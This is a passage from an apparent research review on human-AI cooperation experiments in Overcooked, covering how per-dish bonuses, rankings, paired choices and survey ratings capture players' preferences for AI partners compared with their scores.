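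The screen in that game showed each player's own score next to the team's, which encourages players to compare them. In Overcooked, a delivery earns both cooks the same points, so players have to keep track of who did what to judge their own contribution. A wish to contribute could still affect how people play. In the 20-episode study of Cramped Room, for instance, players delivered a growing share of soups that the agent could have delivered without them. They may have enjoyed being useful, although practice and pay could also explain the increase.

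Surveys that ask only what the agent did can miss that players wanted to do more themselves. The COLE study had people judge the agent's contribution to the task. An agent that does almost everything should get a high mark for that, even from players who would rather have done more.

### Does pay tie preferences to the score?

A bonus for each dish gives players a reason to prefer whichever agent brings in more soup. If pay mattered a lot, preferences should match scores more closely in studies with a bonus than in studies without one.

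Paying players for each dish didn't make their preferences match their scores. Strouse and colleagues paid per dish, and their players still preferred the human-aware agent to one that earned them about as much. McDonald and Gonzalez also paid per dish in their second experiment, and players often chose settings that didn't maximise their pay. Zhang and colleagues paid everyone $11, and scores and ratings agreed, but people in the target game received $5 each and often rejected a high-scoring partner.

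The bonuses may have been too small to matter much. At 10 cents a dish, a player who chooses a pleasant partner over one that delivers one more soup gives up 10 cents for a more pleasant minute of play, which seems reasonable. Some players might have chosen differently for a dollar a dish.

These studies also differ in their agents, tasks and questions, so comparing them is a crude test. A better test would randomly assign people in a single study to different bonuses. Including unscored free play would also help, because Distant Tomato suggests that people try different things when they aren't being scored.

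### What rankings, paired choices and survey items can detect

Some of the disagreement between preferences and scores depends on how researchers ask.

Ranking four agents gives six comparisons from each person, which is a lot of information for one question. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the agents are. Someone who found three agents equally good and one unbearable gives the same kind of answer as someone who saw a small step between each of them. People also have to remember the first agent after playing with the last. In the study by Yu and colleagues, players ranked the agents by how much each one had assisted, so a player who had more fun with an unhelpful agent had no way to say so.

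Players have less to remember when they choose between two partners right after playing with both. Strouse and colleagues used a five-point scale, which lets players say how strongly they preferred one partner. A forced choice makes players with no preference pick one anyway, though over many players these picks should roughly cancel out. Neither method shows whether both partners were good or both were terrible, or why a player preferred one.

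Survey questions can reveal the reasons for players' preferences. They can also show that players dislike every agent on offer, which a ranking cannot. Their weakness is that answers to different questions tend to be correlated, as they may have been in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Ratings can also differ from players' choices. In the *CooT* study, players rated HSP higher than BC for collaboration, but equal numbers chose each as the best agent, and BC teams had scored higher.

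In the target game, survey ratings predicted people's choices with 81 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for scores and other measures of play. This suggests that the ratings contain information missing from the game records. But the ratings and the choice came from the same person at almost the same time, and someone who has already decided which agent they like will probably rate it higher. Mayer and colleagues also tested only a handful of objective measures, so better records of play might narrow the gap.

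Giving players a choice with consequences avoids some of these problems. McDonald and Gonzalez let people pick the partner for their final round, so they had to play with whichever one they chose. Researchers could also use such choices to measure how much a habit bothers players. They could tell players how many soups they had averaged with each of two agents, let them choose one for the next paid episode, and raise a bonus for choosing the awkward agent until they switch. If a player who earns 10 cents per soup chooses the awkward agent only once the bonus reaches 20 cents, its habits bother that player about as much as losing two soups.
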